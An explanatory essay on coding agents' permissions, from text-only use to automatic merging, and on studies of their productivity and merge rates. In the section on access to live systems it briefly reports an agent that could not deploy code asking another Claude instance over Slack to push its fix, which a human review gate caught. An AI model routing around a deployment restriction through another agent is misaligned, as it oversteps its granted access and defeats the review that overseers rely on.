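# What Is Lost When Coding Agents May Suggest Changes but Not Commit Them

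## The steps between an agent's suggestion and running software

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps, such as reading files, editing them and running tests. Earlier AI tools for programmers mostly completed the line or function that a person was typing. Agents came into wide use in 2025. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic coding as the use of autonomous agents "to generate, modify, and submit code". Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and the Copilot agents from GitHub, which also runs the platform where many teams keep their code.

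Many organisations let an agent write code but require a person to approve each change before it joins the team's shared code. This slows work down because someone has to find time to review every change, but it also gives the reviewer a chance to stop a bad change before it reaches customers. Weighing the delay against the protection requires knowing when the review happens and what the agent has already done by then.

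### The path of one change

Suppose an online shop prints 4 March as 03/04 on its invoices, and British customers read it as 3 April. Someone files a bug report and assigns it to an agent. The agent finds the code that formats dates, edits two lines, adds a test for the British format and runs the tests. At this point these changes exist only in the agent's working copy.

The agent then makes a commit, a saved set of code changes with a short description. It does this on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the team's main version untouched. In everyday speech, "committing" a change usually means putting it into the shared code, and that tends to be what people mean when they say agents may not commit. Programmers use the word only for saving the changes. A commit on a private branch doesn't affect colleagues or customers, and the agent can discard it.

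The agent proposes adding the fix to the shared code by opening a pull request, which some platforms call a merge request. Reviewers can comment on the proposal, approve it or reject it. In one example from Watanabe and colleagues, Claude Code wrote both the code and the pull request's description, and developers then added several commits to improve the result.

Opening the pull request starts the automated checks, which are tests, security scans and other programs that run on every proposed change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes the checks at Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji is technical lead. They include static analysis (inspecting code without running it), the test suite and a trial run of any change to the database's structure. For the date fix, such checks would show whether the new test passes and whether an old one now fails, but not that the shop also has American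 customers, who liked the dates as they were.

That is more the job of human review. A colleague compares the old and new lines side by side, writes any comments, and then approves the change or asks for another attempt. A substantive review is one with at least one written comment. An approval without any comment is a silent approval, and it may or may not reflect careful reading.

GitHub administrators can enforce this step by protecting a branch so that nobody can merge into it without a passing check and an approval from someone other than the author. Bashi AI protected its main branch this way. Each approval there covered one exact version of the change, so if another commit arrived afterwards, GitHub cancelled the approval and the reviewer had to give it again. Manji counted 106 such cancellations on 84 of 332 pull requests in under three weeks. In 29 cases, the new commit had only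 brought the branch up to date with the main branch.

The merge makes the change part of the shared code, and everyone's later work builds on it. Customers may still see the old dates until deployment, the step that installs the merged code on the machines they use. Some teams deploy minutes after each merge. Bashi AI kept a second protected branch for releases and merged into it five times in twelve weeks; each push to that branch deployed automatically. The order of the steps also varies between companies. According to Manji, Anthropic has moved its automated testing to after the merge and before deployment.

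If the new dates are wrong, the team can do a rollback, which puts the previous version back on the machines. It can also merge a revert, a later change that undoes the earlier one in the shared code. Researchers often count reverts as a rough sign of defects. Both remedies work well when the wrong dates only appeared on a screen, but less well when the faulty code has spent a weekend writing them into customers' records, because restoring old code does not repair the data.

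### Three levels of permission

Organisations differ in how far along this path they let the agent go. Three arrangements cover most of the practice.

| Step | Text-only use | Human-approved merging | Automatic merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit files and run tests | Person | Agent | Agent |
| Commit on a branch | Person | Agent | Agent |
| Open the pull request | Person | Agent or person | Agent or person |
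| Approve the change | Person | Person | No person; automated checks, sometimes with an AI reviewer |
| Merge | Person | Person, or the platform once a person has approved | Agent or platform |

In text-only use, the AI proposes code without executing anything, and a person accepts, copies or runs the code. Copilot code review, for example, reads a pull request and attaches suggested changes to particular lines. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its agents, a person can apply a suggestion "with a couple of clicks"; until then the suggestion is only a comment. Similarly, when a chat assistant prints a corrected date function, the person pastes it in, runs the tests and reports what failed.

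Copilot's command-line tool can edit files and run commands, but by default it asks the user before each such action, so a person reviews each step long before anyone decides whether to merge the code. Users can also switch the prompts off, and GitHub notes that people who run the tool in autopilot mode typically grant it full permissions. Users of other tools also seem to be reading prompts less. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, a conversation that the programmer Willison (2026) published in July, Cat Wu of Anthropic recalled reading every permission prompt "extremely carefully" when Claude Code was new. Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar could no longer remember pressing "allow".

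Under human-approved merging, the agent can do everything up to the merge. The Copilot cloud agent, for example, takes on a task, works in a temporary environment behind a firewall, runs tests and commits the result to a single branch. GitHub does not let it push directly to the main branch or reach other repositories (a repository is one project's store of code). A person then reads the proposal and approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. Where a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who gave the agent the task does not count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so a second person has to agree. Without this rule, one developer could request a change and approve it alone.

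Even a commit on a branch can do harm, because pushing code can start automated workflows, and those may have access to passwords and other secrets. An agent that altered a workflow file could in principle misuse these secrets before anyone reviewed the pull request. GitHub therefore holds back the workflows on Copilot's pull requests until a person has looked at the changes and approved the run. This delays the agent's test results. In March 2026 GitHub began letting administrators remove this approval step, and its *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) gives faster iteration as the reason, "despite the risks".

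Under automatic merging, a change joins the shared code once the automated checks pass, and no person approves that particular change. GitHub now sells tools that make this possible. When a user turns on Agent Merge in the Copilot app, the agent fixes failing checks, resolves conflicts with other people's work, answers review comments and, in GitHub's description, merges the pull request "as soon as GitHub allows". The repository's rules determine when that is. If they require human approval, Agent Merge has to wait for it, and the process is still human-approved merging.

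Since September 2026, however, Copilot has been able to submit an approval that counts toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths, so that Copilot might approve a change to the help pages but not one to the payment code. With the option on, in a repository that requires one approval, a change within those paths can reach the shared code without any person agreeing to it. This is in some tension with GitHub's advice in the *Application card* that customers use Copilot's reviews to supplement human ones, not to replace them.

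### Access to live systems

Under any of these arrangements, an agent needs credentials for the systems customers are using before it can read a production database, restart a server or delete a table. An organisation can grant those credentials with or without the right to merge.

Anthropic separates writing a fix from deploying it. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, describes an agent that starts work when an alarm goes off. It reads the production logs, traces the fault, writes the report and sometimes writes the corrected code. It cannot deploy that code, which has to go through a separate process with its own reviewers. The agent once asked another Claude instance over Slack to push a fix, and a human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concludes that an agent's access to other agents counts as part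 of its own access.

Security teams worry more about the reverse combination, an agent that isn't allowed to merge but has a database password. It can delete records with one command, without a pull request for a reviewer to reject, so a rule about merging gives no protection. Such accidents are a reason to guard passwords, but they provide little evidence about whether a person should approve each merge.

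In practice, one permission can still include the other. At Bashi AI, merging into the release branch triggered deployment, so anyone who could merge there could change the running product. Many repositories also contain the files that configure the servers. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), a study of 26,999 pull requests, examined agents' changes that touched both application code and deployment files. Between 43% and 56% of these changes merged without any outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes.

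### Two comparisons

A rule that lets agents suggest changes but not commit them can mean two different things, and what is lost depends on which one an organisation has adopted.

Taken literally, the rule prescribes text-only use, and the alternative is human-approved merging. A person approves the result in both cases, but with human-approved merging the agent can first run its own tests, see them fail and try again, while with text-only use a person has to copy code and error messages back and forth. Choosing between them requires weighing evidence about finished work against the added risk of letting an agent run commands.

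In its looser and more common sense, the rule requires a person to approve each merge, and the alternative is automatic merging. The agent does the same work either way, but under the rule the pull request waits for a person, who might catch something the automated checks missed.

Letting an agent run tests and letting it commit without approval are separate decisions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If agents that can run tests fix far more bugs than assistants that only print code, a team has good reason to give its agent a branch and a test environment, but that result doesn't help the team decide whether to drop the approval.

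For most of 2025, agents were new and hardly anyone let them merge, so the pressing choice was between text-only use and human-approved merging. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, reconstructed the history of 29,585 pull requests from five AI tools, 94% of them from the second and third quarters of that year. For Cursor, Devin and Copilot, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests but authorised the merge in fewer than 0.1%. The people who authorised merges did not necessarily read much first, since 76.5% of the pull requests from OpenAI's tool went straight from first draft to an outcome with no recorded review stage.

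Agents' share of the work has since grown quickly. More than 40% of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). The September count was 110 million, about six times the March number. The figures do not show how many pull requests were merged or who approved them. They do show that letting an agent edit files and prepare a proposal has become common practice, and teams that still confine AI to text are choosing against it.

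Some companies have begun to automate the approval of code changes. When Anthropic launched its automated reviewer, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said the tool would not approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". By July 2026, Wu was telling Willison that some changes to the outer layers of Claude Code were merged automatically after review by the tool alone. Changes to the core still needed approval from a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the program. Clinton says Anthropic, which reports more than 30,000 merges a day, sorts code across the company by risk and keeps strict human approval for some entire codebases. The software firm Intercom, by Clinton's account, automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, sends each change to as many as seven specialised AI reviewers, and its review system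 approves clean code and blocks merges when it finds serious problems.

Some teams may have let agents approve changes without deciding to. Bashi AI required an approval from someone other than the author, and from 3 October 2026 all 263 merges into its main branch, excluding routine updates by a bot, met that rule. Manji found that for 71 of them, the only valid approval was submitted by an agent through Manji's own account. Manji had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which were which. GitHub's log shows all 71 as ordinary approvals by Manji, the technical lead. A study that distinguishes people from agents by account, as Chung and Hassan had to, would count such approvals as human.

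## How much finished work each added permission has brought

Code is much easier to count than finished work. GitHub logs every commit and pull request, but merged code can wait months before a customer uses it. To measure finished work, researchers look for later events, such as a release (a numbered version that a project publishes) or a task that a company closes once the code is running. Two large studies from 2026 did this for AI-assisted work, and both found that coding agents brought a good deal more code but a much smaller increase in finished work. Neither study compared teams that let agents merge with teams that didn't, so they provide only indirect evidence of what is lost by requiring approval.

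### Three kinds of tool on GitHub

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers using GitHub's public records and internal usage data from Microsoft, GitHub's owner. They distinguished three kinds of tool, which correspond roughly to the steps from text-only use to human-approved merging. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer keeps or discards it. Interactive agents edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

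Developers tend to try a new tool when they are busy and would have written more code anyway. To allow for this, the researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over a twelve-week period and who opened a pull request at the same point one year earlier. They chose matches from the year before because many developers with no visible AI use in 2025 may have been using it privately. They then measured how much each adopter's weekly output changed from its own earlier average, and subtracted the matched developer's change. The table gives the results for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

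| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files touched | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not reported |

The last column counts only what the agents produced, as a share of the developer's earlier output, so the columns can be added together. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete alone, 140% with autocomplete and interactive agents, and 180% with all three. With all three, projects rise by about 50% and releases by about 30%. A revised version of the paper covers more than 500,000 developers and puts the gains at 240% for commits, 80% for projects and again 30% for releases, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers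 Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article that the site labels as AI-generated.

Autocomplete and interactive agents account for all of the 30% in the table. Autonomous agents cannot publish a release, so the researchers gave no figure for them. Many developers in the interactive column also used autonomous agents, and any help these gave with releases is already counted in the 20%. The paper therefore has no separate estimate of how much more work a team finishes when an agent may commit to a branch and open its own pull requests, which is the last permission before merging.

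The percentages are also averages across people, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a gain of 100%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, who averaged about 20 commits a week. For autonomous agents, the gains were 105% and 7%. Among the most active developers, the combined gain from all three tools was about 90%, half the headline figure. A company with full-time programmers should probably expect a gain closer to 90%.

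Two comparisons support the basic result. Earlier field experiments found that autocomplete had an effect of about 26%, not far from the 36% here. The researchers also ran their method on Docker, a packaging tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if that whole rise came from people adopting new tools when they were busy, it would explain only a small part of the 109% for interactive agents. The release figures are less reliable. They cover only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting, and the gain was 29% among Claude Code's users but close to zero for Copilot's interactive agent and for Codex. Demirer and colleagues point out that Claude Code's early users may have been more skilled.

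### Permission to run code, or a better model

The table shows the gain in commits tripling from 36% with autocomplete to 109% with agents that can edit files and run tests, but this increase can't be credited to the added permissions alone. The autocomplete figures come from 2022 and the agent figures from 2025, and the models improved enormously in between. Results for people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks suggest how much the model matters. The effect on their commits settled down over the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November, although the kind of tool had stayed the same.

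The study also leaves out the most common form of text-only use today, asking a chatbot for code and pasting in the answer. The researchers could not isolate chatbots' effect on programming because people use them for too many other things. The study therefore does not compare a current model that can run its code with the same model confined to text.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the number of lines of code each of the company's engineers merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste. It rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer, and by the second quarter the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

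This fits the idea that being able to run code matters, but Anthropic had no comparison group, its models were improving over the same months, and it sells the product. The company warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic expects the truth was somewhat lower. In an October securities filing, it put code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the filing uses the same measure, engineers would have had to become more than five times as productive in three months. That is hard to believe; more likely, lines of code no longer track productivity closely.

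Randomised trials avoid these problems, though the best-known one is now out of date. In 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI on. With early-2025 tools, they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* recounts that they believed AI had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to be careful with polls like Anthropic's. METR then ran a follow-up with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, although both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. By then it was also hard to find developers willing to work without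 it. Neither trial tested the effect of letting the AI do more without asking, because they varied only whether developers could use it.

### Why so little of the extra code becomes a release

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which software passes through the six layers in the table, from lines of code to releases. Each layer combines the previous layer's output with further effort, such as checking, making design decisions and fitting parts together. Extra code helps only to the extent that it can replace that effort.

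Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is zero, two inputs work only in fixed proportions, so a bicycle factory with more frames but no more wheels makes no more bicycles. When it is well above one, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. The researchers estimate that it is about 0.25 for AI output and human effort, which is much closer to fixed proportions.

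They fitted the model to the autocomplete figures, because autocomplete acts only on the writing of code and everything after that is human work. Let G stand for a layer's output relative to its level before adoption, so that 1.5 means 50% more. With human effort unchanged, the fitted model gives:

G at the next layer = (0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the weight on the previous layer's output, and the 0.25 is the weight on human effort (it equals the elasticity only by coincidence). The elasticity determines the exponent, (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so G starts at 3.28 and falls to 1.54, 1.30, 1.19, 1.13 and finally 1.09 over the next five layers. The model therefore predicts 9% more releases, against a measured 10%. Even with an unlimited supply of code, it would predict only about 9%. If the model is right, autocomplete had already brought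 nearly all the extra releases that writing code faster could bring.

Interactive agents did better than this in the middle layers (files, commits and pull requests). When the researchers assumed that these agents, too, only wrote lines, the model underpredicted those gains by roughly two-thirds, so they conclude that the agents were helping directly with the later steps. In the model, a gain of a given size adds more to releases the closer it comes to the release step, because fewer human steps remain to shrink it. This gives some theoretical support to automatic merging, which would take the human out of one more step.

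The model cannot show that dropping an approval would help. It assumes that AI output is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it, and that each piece needs less review when the AI is better. A company that changes its merge rule still has the same AI, so in the model each piece needs as much review as before. The researchers also call the model highly stylised and the fit suggestive, which seems fair for two parameters chosen to match five numbers.

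It is also unclear how much of the loss in these data is due to approval. The researchers collected activity only from main branches, so most of the commits they counted had presumably already been merged. For interactive agents, the gain fell from 109% in commits to 20% in releases, and much of that drop probably came after the merge, because somebody still has to decide what belongs in the next version, test it and publish it. Projects may also be putting more into each release, which a count of releases would not show.

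In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to move people towards the end of the process, where they merge, release and maintain software. The article also suggests using AI to reduce the bureaucracy around approvals.

Even when more software is released, people may not use more of it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not grow. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. It is unclear whether the new apps were worse or people just had no more time for apps.

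### What happened inside companies

Many developers on public GitHub work in their spare time, and some presumably approve their own changes. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers commercial teams, where approval rules matter most. Its data come from Jellyfish, which makes software that companies use to monitor their engineering teams. The August 2026 version includes about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The two Harvard economists measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a program for assigning and tracking tasks. An issue counts as resolved once its code is running in the live product.

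The economists used a staggered difference-in-differences design. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because legal review, security checks and pilot projects took longer at some than at others. The economists compared the change in output at firms that had just adopted the tools with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet done so. This works if output would have changed similarly in both groups without the tools, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

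AI assistants, which suggest code in the editor or in a chat window, increased lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents increased lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The number of resolved issues did not rise significantly with either kind of tool, and for agents the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%.

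Larger issues might have hidden a real gain, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change. They also found no significant change in the number of engineers, so there is no sign that firms used a gain to shrink their teams, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a cut of up to 13.8%.

A newer version, which appeared on 14 November, covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026, so it includes several months of stronger models. Its figures below come from *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* by the software writer Woodruff (2026), except the August figures for review time and comments, which come from Pipeline Mag.

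| Change after a firm adopted agents | August version, 718 firms | November version, 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise, at most 12% | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The November estimate for resolved issues is slightly above the highest value the August version allowed. Finished work may have started to respond as the models improved, but the set of firms also changed between versions, and the new estimate is only borderline significant. In both versions, the amount of code grew much faster than finished work, and reviews became longer.

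### Slow approval or poor drafts

The case for automatic merging depends on why reviews take so long. If good changes are waiting because reviewers are busy, automatic merging would get them out sooner. But if the agents' drafts are poor and reviewers are right to send them back, automatic merging would put the faults into the shared code, where somebody would have to fix them.

None of these studies included the experiment that would separate the two, in which the same agents do the same kinds of tasks and the changes that wait for a person are randomly chosen. Merge rights also varied too little among Jellyfish's customers to substitute for such an experiment. Arcolano, Jellyfish's research head, said in Platform Engineering's *AI benchmarks* (2026) that no company in the data was letting agents ship code straight to production. Chen and Stratton compared firms with agents to firms without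 them, and people reviewed the code in both.

There is evidence of queues for approval. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed. Every change on the engineer's project needed approval from the same senior colleague, who got to the junior's code roughly once a week. Woodruff reports that in the November version, changes waited 59.9% longer before a reviewer picked them up. That wait is hard to shorten by assigning more people, because in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code. Outside Jellyfish's data, O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* describes records of 28 million runs of automated checks at CircleCI, a company that hosts them, with heavy activity on branches and flat or declining throughput on main. A queue for approval would produce that pattern, but failing tests would produce a very similar one.

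But a longer wait doesn't by itself reduce how much a team finishes. If every approval takes a week longer, each change arrives a week late, but after the first week the team finishes as many changes per month as before. Monthly output stays lower only if reviewers keep falling further behind, if authors give up or stop work while they wait, or if reviewing takes hours that people would otherwise have spent building. Some evidence supports the last of these. The November version estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% after firms adopted agents, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Automatic merging would free some of those review hours.

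The evidence that the drafts were poor comes mainly from how reviewers responded to them. Pipeline Mag reports that in the August version, the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes rose from 13% to about 25%. Pull requests had not become larger, so size does not explain the increase. In the November version, reviewers also spent 58.5% longer on each review once they had started, which a queue alone would not explain.

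As a rough calculation, suppose a firm used to open 100 pull requests a month, and reviewers requested changes on 13 and accepted 87 unchanged. With agents, it opens 123 and reviewers request changes on about 31, so about 92 go through unchanged, 6% more than before. Chen and Stratton could not detect a rise in finished work and ruled out one above 12%, which is roughly what one would expect if most of the extra drafts were sent back for repairs. The example is crude because authors fix many of the returned changes and merge them later, but those repairs take time.

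Reviewers may also have become stricter. The same junior engineer said their company began requiring a senior colleague to approve AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Such a rule could increase requests for changes even if the drafts were as good as before. This was one account from 21 interviews, so it is hard to know how common such rules were.

Several findings seem to count against the idea that agents' drafts are poor. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects and found that they needed no more follow-up work per line than people's and showed signs of security problems no more often. Jellyfish, describing an earlier version of Chen and Stratton's paper, said code quality did not seem to be suffering. The November version found no significant change in bug reports per developer. But follow-up work and bug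 reports mostly reflect code that has already been reviewed, so good results could mean that the drafts were good or that reviewers had fixed them. Woodruff favours the second explanation and describes review as a safeguard that works under heavy load. That is a reasonable reading of the company data, though the same data would also fit drafts that were good from the start.

Public GitHub data are also inconclusive. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests there got fewer reviews and less discussion than people's and were merged several times faster. The opposite happened at Jellyfish's customers. These trends also reversed under other, equally defensible analyses of the GitHub data.

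Poor drafts probably explain a good part of the missing output in the August data, which end in March 2026. Anthropic reports that many of its staff believe Claude's code was still worse than their own in late 2025 and reached rough parity only by mid-2026. If they are right, waiting should account for a larger share of the loss as drafts improve, and the case for automatic merging should get stronger. The November version offers only mixed support for this, because finished work rose more than before but active review still took much longer than it had before firms adopted agents.

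Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. Woodruff reports that in their model, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, and rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. The larger increase depends on reviews becoming faster. A company that merged changes automatically, without review, would get the same increase only if its reviews had been contributing nothing.

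The amount at stake today is much smaller. In the November figures, pull requests rose by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%. If resolved issues had risen as much as pull requests, these firms would have closed about 19% more issues than they did. They might have gained more than that if engineers freed from reviewing had built other things, but some of the 19% was never available because the pull requests needed repair. In the August data, reviewers requested no changes on about three-quarters of pull requests, and merging those automatically would have saved the wait for review. Reviewers wanted fixes on the remaining quarter, and merging those as they stood would often have left the task unfinished.

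## How often people accept AI changes, and what the figures show

People accept and reject code for many reasons besides its quality, so the approval rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the approval step is essential or a waste of time. This is true even if reviewers approve nearly everything an agent proposes, or reject half of it.

Researchers use the acceptance rate for AI suggestions shown in an editor and the merge rate for pull requests. The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions the programmer keeps, so it describes text-only use. The merge rate is the share of pull requests that are merged, and it describes agents that prepare a whole change for someone to approve.

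### Suggestions in the editor

In early 2022, GitHub Copilot was an autocomplete tool in free preview. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) matched usage data with survey answers from 2,047 users. Over four weeks, the average user saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504 of them, or 27%.

Accepting a suggestion only meant putting it into the file. After 30 seconds, 64% of accepted suggestions were unchanged, and after ten minutes 46% were. A looser test allowed edits to just under a third of the text, and 76% passed it after ten minutes. So for every 100 suggestions, programmers accepted 27. Ten minutes later, about 12 of those were unchanged and another 8 were mostly unchanged.

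The rate seems to have changed little since then, although the models have improved greatly. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports a rate of about 30% for the cloud-based completion tool from JetBrains, a maker of programming editors. Developers using Copilot accepted about 30% of suggestions at Accenture and 33% at ZoomInfo, according to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025). ZoomInfo's developers accepted only 20% of suggested lines of code, presumably because they kept short suggestions more often than long ones.

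This is probably partly because companies decide which suggestions to show. JetBrains shows only about a third of the completions that still fit the code by the time they are ready. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that dismissals per user fell by 22% when GitHub's engineers stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, without changing the model. Ziegler and colleagues warned that a company could also raise the rate by cutting each suggestion in half, since one acceptance would then usually become two.

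Programmers also do much of their checking after they accept. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) followed 5,831 completions that 1,141 developers had accepted from models dating from 2024 and early 2025. Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes. They tended to keep nearly all of a completion or delete it, and rarely repaired much. At Google, 54% of the characters from ordinary code completion were still in the file after half an hour. *Smart Paste* (2025) reports that 58% remained for a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and that developers accepted 45% of its suggestions.

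Programmers can reject a suggestion at a glance, and most rejected suggestions probably just weren't what the person wanted to type. A 30% acceptance rate therefore doesn't mean programmers stopped 70 harmful changes out of every 100.

Agents write much more code at a time, and people keep a larger share of it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have their work with agents logged. Of the code agents wrote, 59.4% had been committed by September 2026. People deleted about 30% before committing, and agents rewrote about 8%.

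People kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the committed code, a style known as vibe coding, and 55.9% in sessions where people and agents both contributed code. Baumann and colleagues point out that people may have kept more because the code was better or because they checked it less. Their security results suggest less checking, though the sessions may have involved different kinds of software. A scanning program found about 3.8 times as many new weaknesses per committed line in vibe-coded work as in code that people wrote themselves, and about 3.2 times as many as in code written jointly.

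### Merge rates by agent and task

Merge rates are much higher than acceptance rates. Watanabe and colleagues studied 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. Projects merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of pull requests that the same developers made without it. Of the merged Claude Code requests, 54.9% contained only the original commit, so nobody had revised them after submission. Projects therefore merged 46% of all the submitted Claude Code requests unchanged, which is not much lower than the 53% for the developers' other pull requests.

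Three larger studies used AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, mostly from 2025. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 requests to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from users who like a project) and found that 71.5% were merged.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 Python projects. Agents wrote 9,428 of them. The projects merged 77% of the agents' pull requests and about 85% of those written by people.

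*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,799 closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars, each with at least one comment from a person. The projects merged 63% of them.

| Merge rate | Ehsani and colleagues | Peralta and colleagues | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, raw | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
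| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 71.0% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 71.4% | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 61.0% | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 53.6% | 37.8% | 43.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 59.6% |

The last column comes from a statistical model that allows for some projects merging far more than others. Codex drops from 90.0% to 73.5%, which suggests that much of its lead came from heavy use in projects that merged nearly everything. Claude Code rises to first place, but its lead over Codex could be due to chance.

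These figures are a poor guide to which agent writes the best code. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code each come first in at least one column, and Copilot moves from last place to third. Much stronger models have also replaced the ones that wrote these changes.

The differences between kinds of task are more consistent. In the data from Ehsani and colleagues, projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, 79% of changes to the automated checks, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. The number of requests from each agent doesn't explain this pattern, which also appears within single agents. Codex's rate was 92% for documentation and 68% for performance, and Copilot's was 61% and 27%. Small, self-contained changes are easier to write and check, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found high rates for typo corrections, documentation and settings, but lower rates for new functions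 and for code that connects a program to a language model.

A kind of change can be merged often and still be risky. In the Python projects, changes to software licences and to the handling of access keys had some of the highest merge rates, though there were few such changes. A mistake in either could have serious consequences.

### Why samples disagree

Some of the difference between agents arises before anyone opens a pull request. In 2025, Codex usually showed users a finished change and let them decide whether to turn it into a pull request, whereas Copilot opened a draft pull request when it started work. A user could therefore discard a bad Codex draft before it entered these studies' data, but a bad Copilot draft stayed on GitHub as an unmerged pull request. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, note that AIDev doesn't separate pull requests that agents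 submitted on their own from those that people told them to submit.

When the person who asked for a change also merges it, a high merge rate mostly shows that developers wanted the changes they had requested. This probably happened often in the study by Watanabe and colleagues. For a fair comparison, they needed developers who had also contributed to the same project without Claude Code, so they dropped the 176 of 743 pull requests that lacked a match. This favoured regular contributors, who know what the project wants and often have the right to merge. Half of the merged Claude Code pull requests went in within 1.23 hours. Nachuma and Zibran found that the median decision time was under an hour for Codex's pull requests, 9 hours for Devin's and 13 hours for Copilot's. A very quick decision may mean that the change was simple, that its requester merged it or that nobody reviewed it.

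More popular projects seem to merge a smaller share of AI changes. Among closed pull requests in AIDev, the merge rate is about 77% for projects with more than 100 stars and 61% for those with at least 500. Popular projects get more proposals from strangers and can probably be more selective.

Researchers also differ in how they treat undecided requests. Ehsani and colleagues counted them as not merged, while Watanabe and colleagues and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues left them out. The choice affects Copilot's merge rate most. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) studied the 8,106 bug fixes in AIDev for *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* and found that projects had merged 42% of Copilot's, closed 36% and left 22% open. Excluding the open requests raises Copilot's merge rate to 54%. Devin's rises only from 43% to 44%, because few of its requests were still open.

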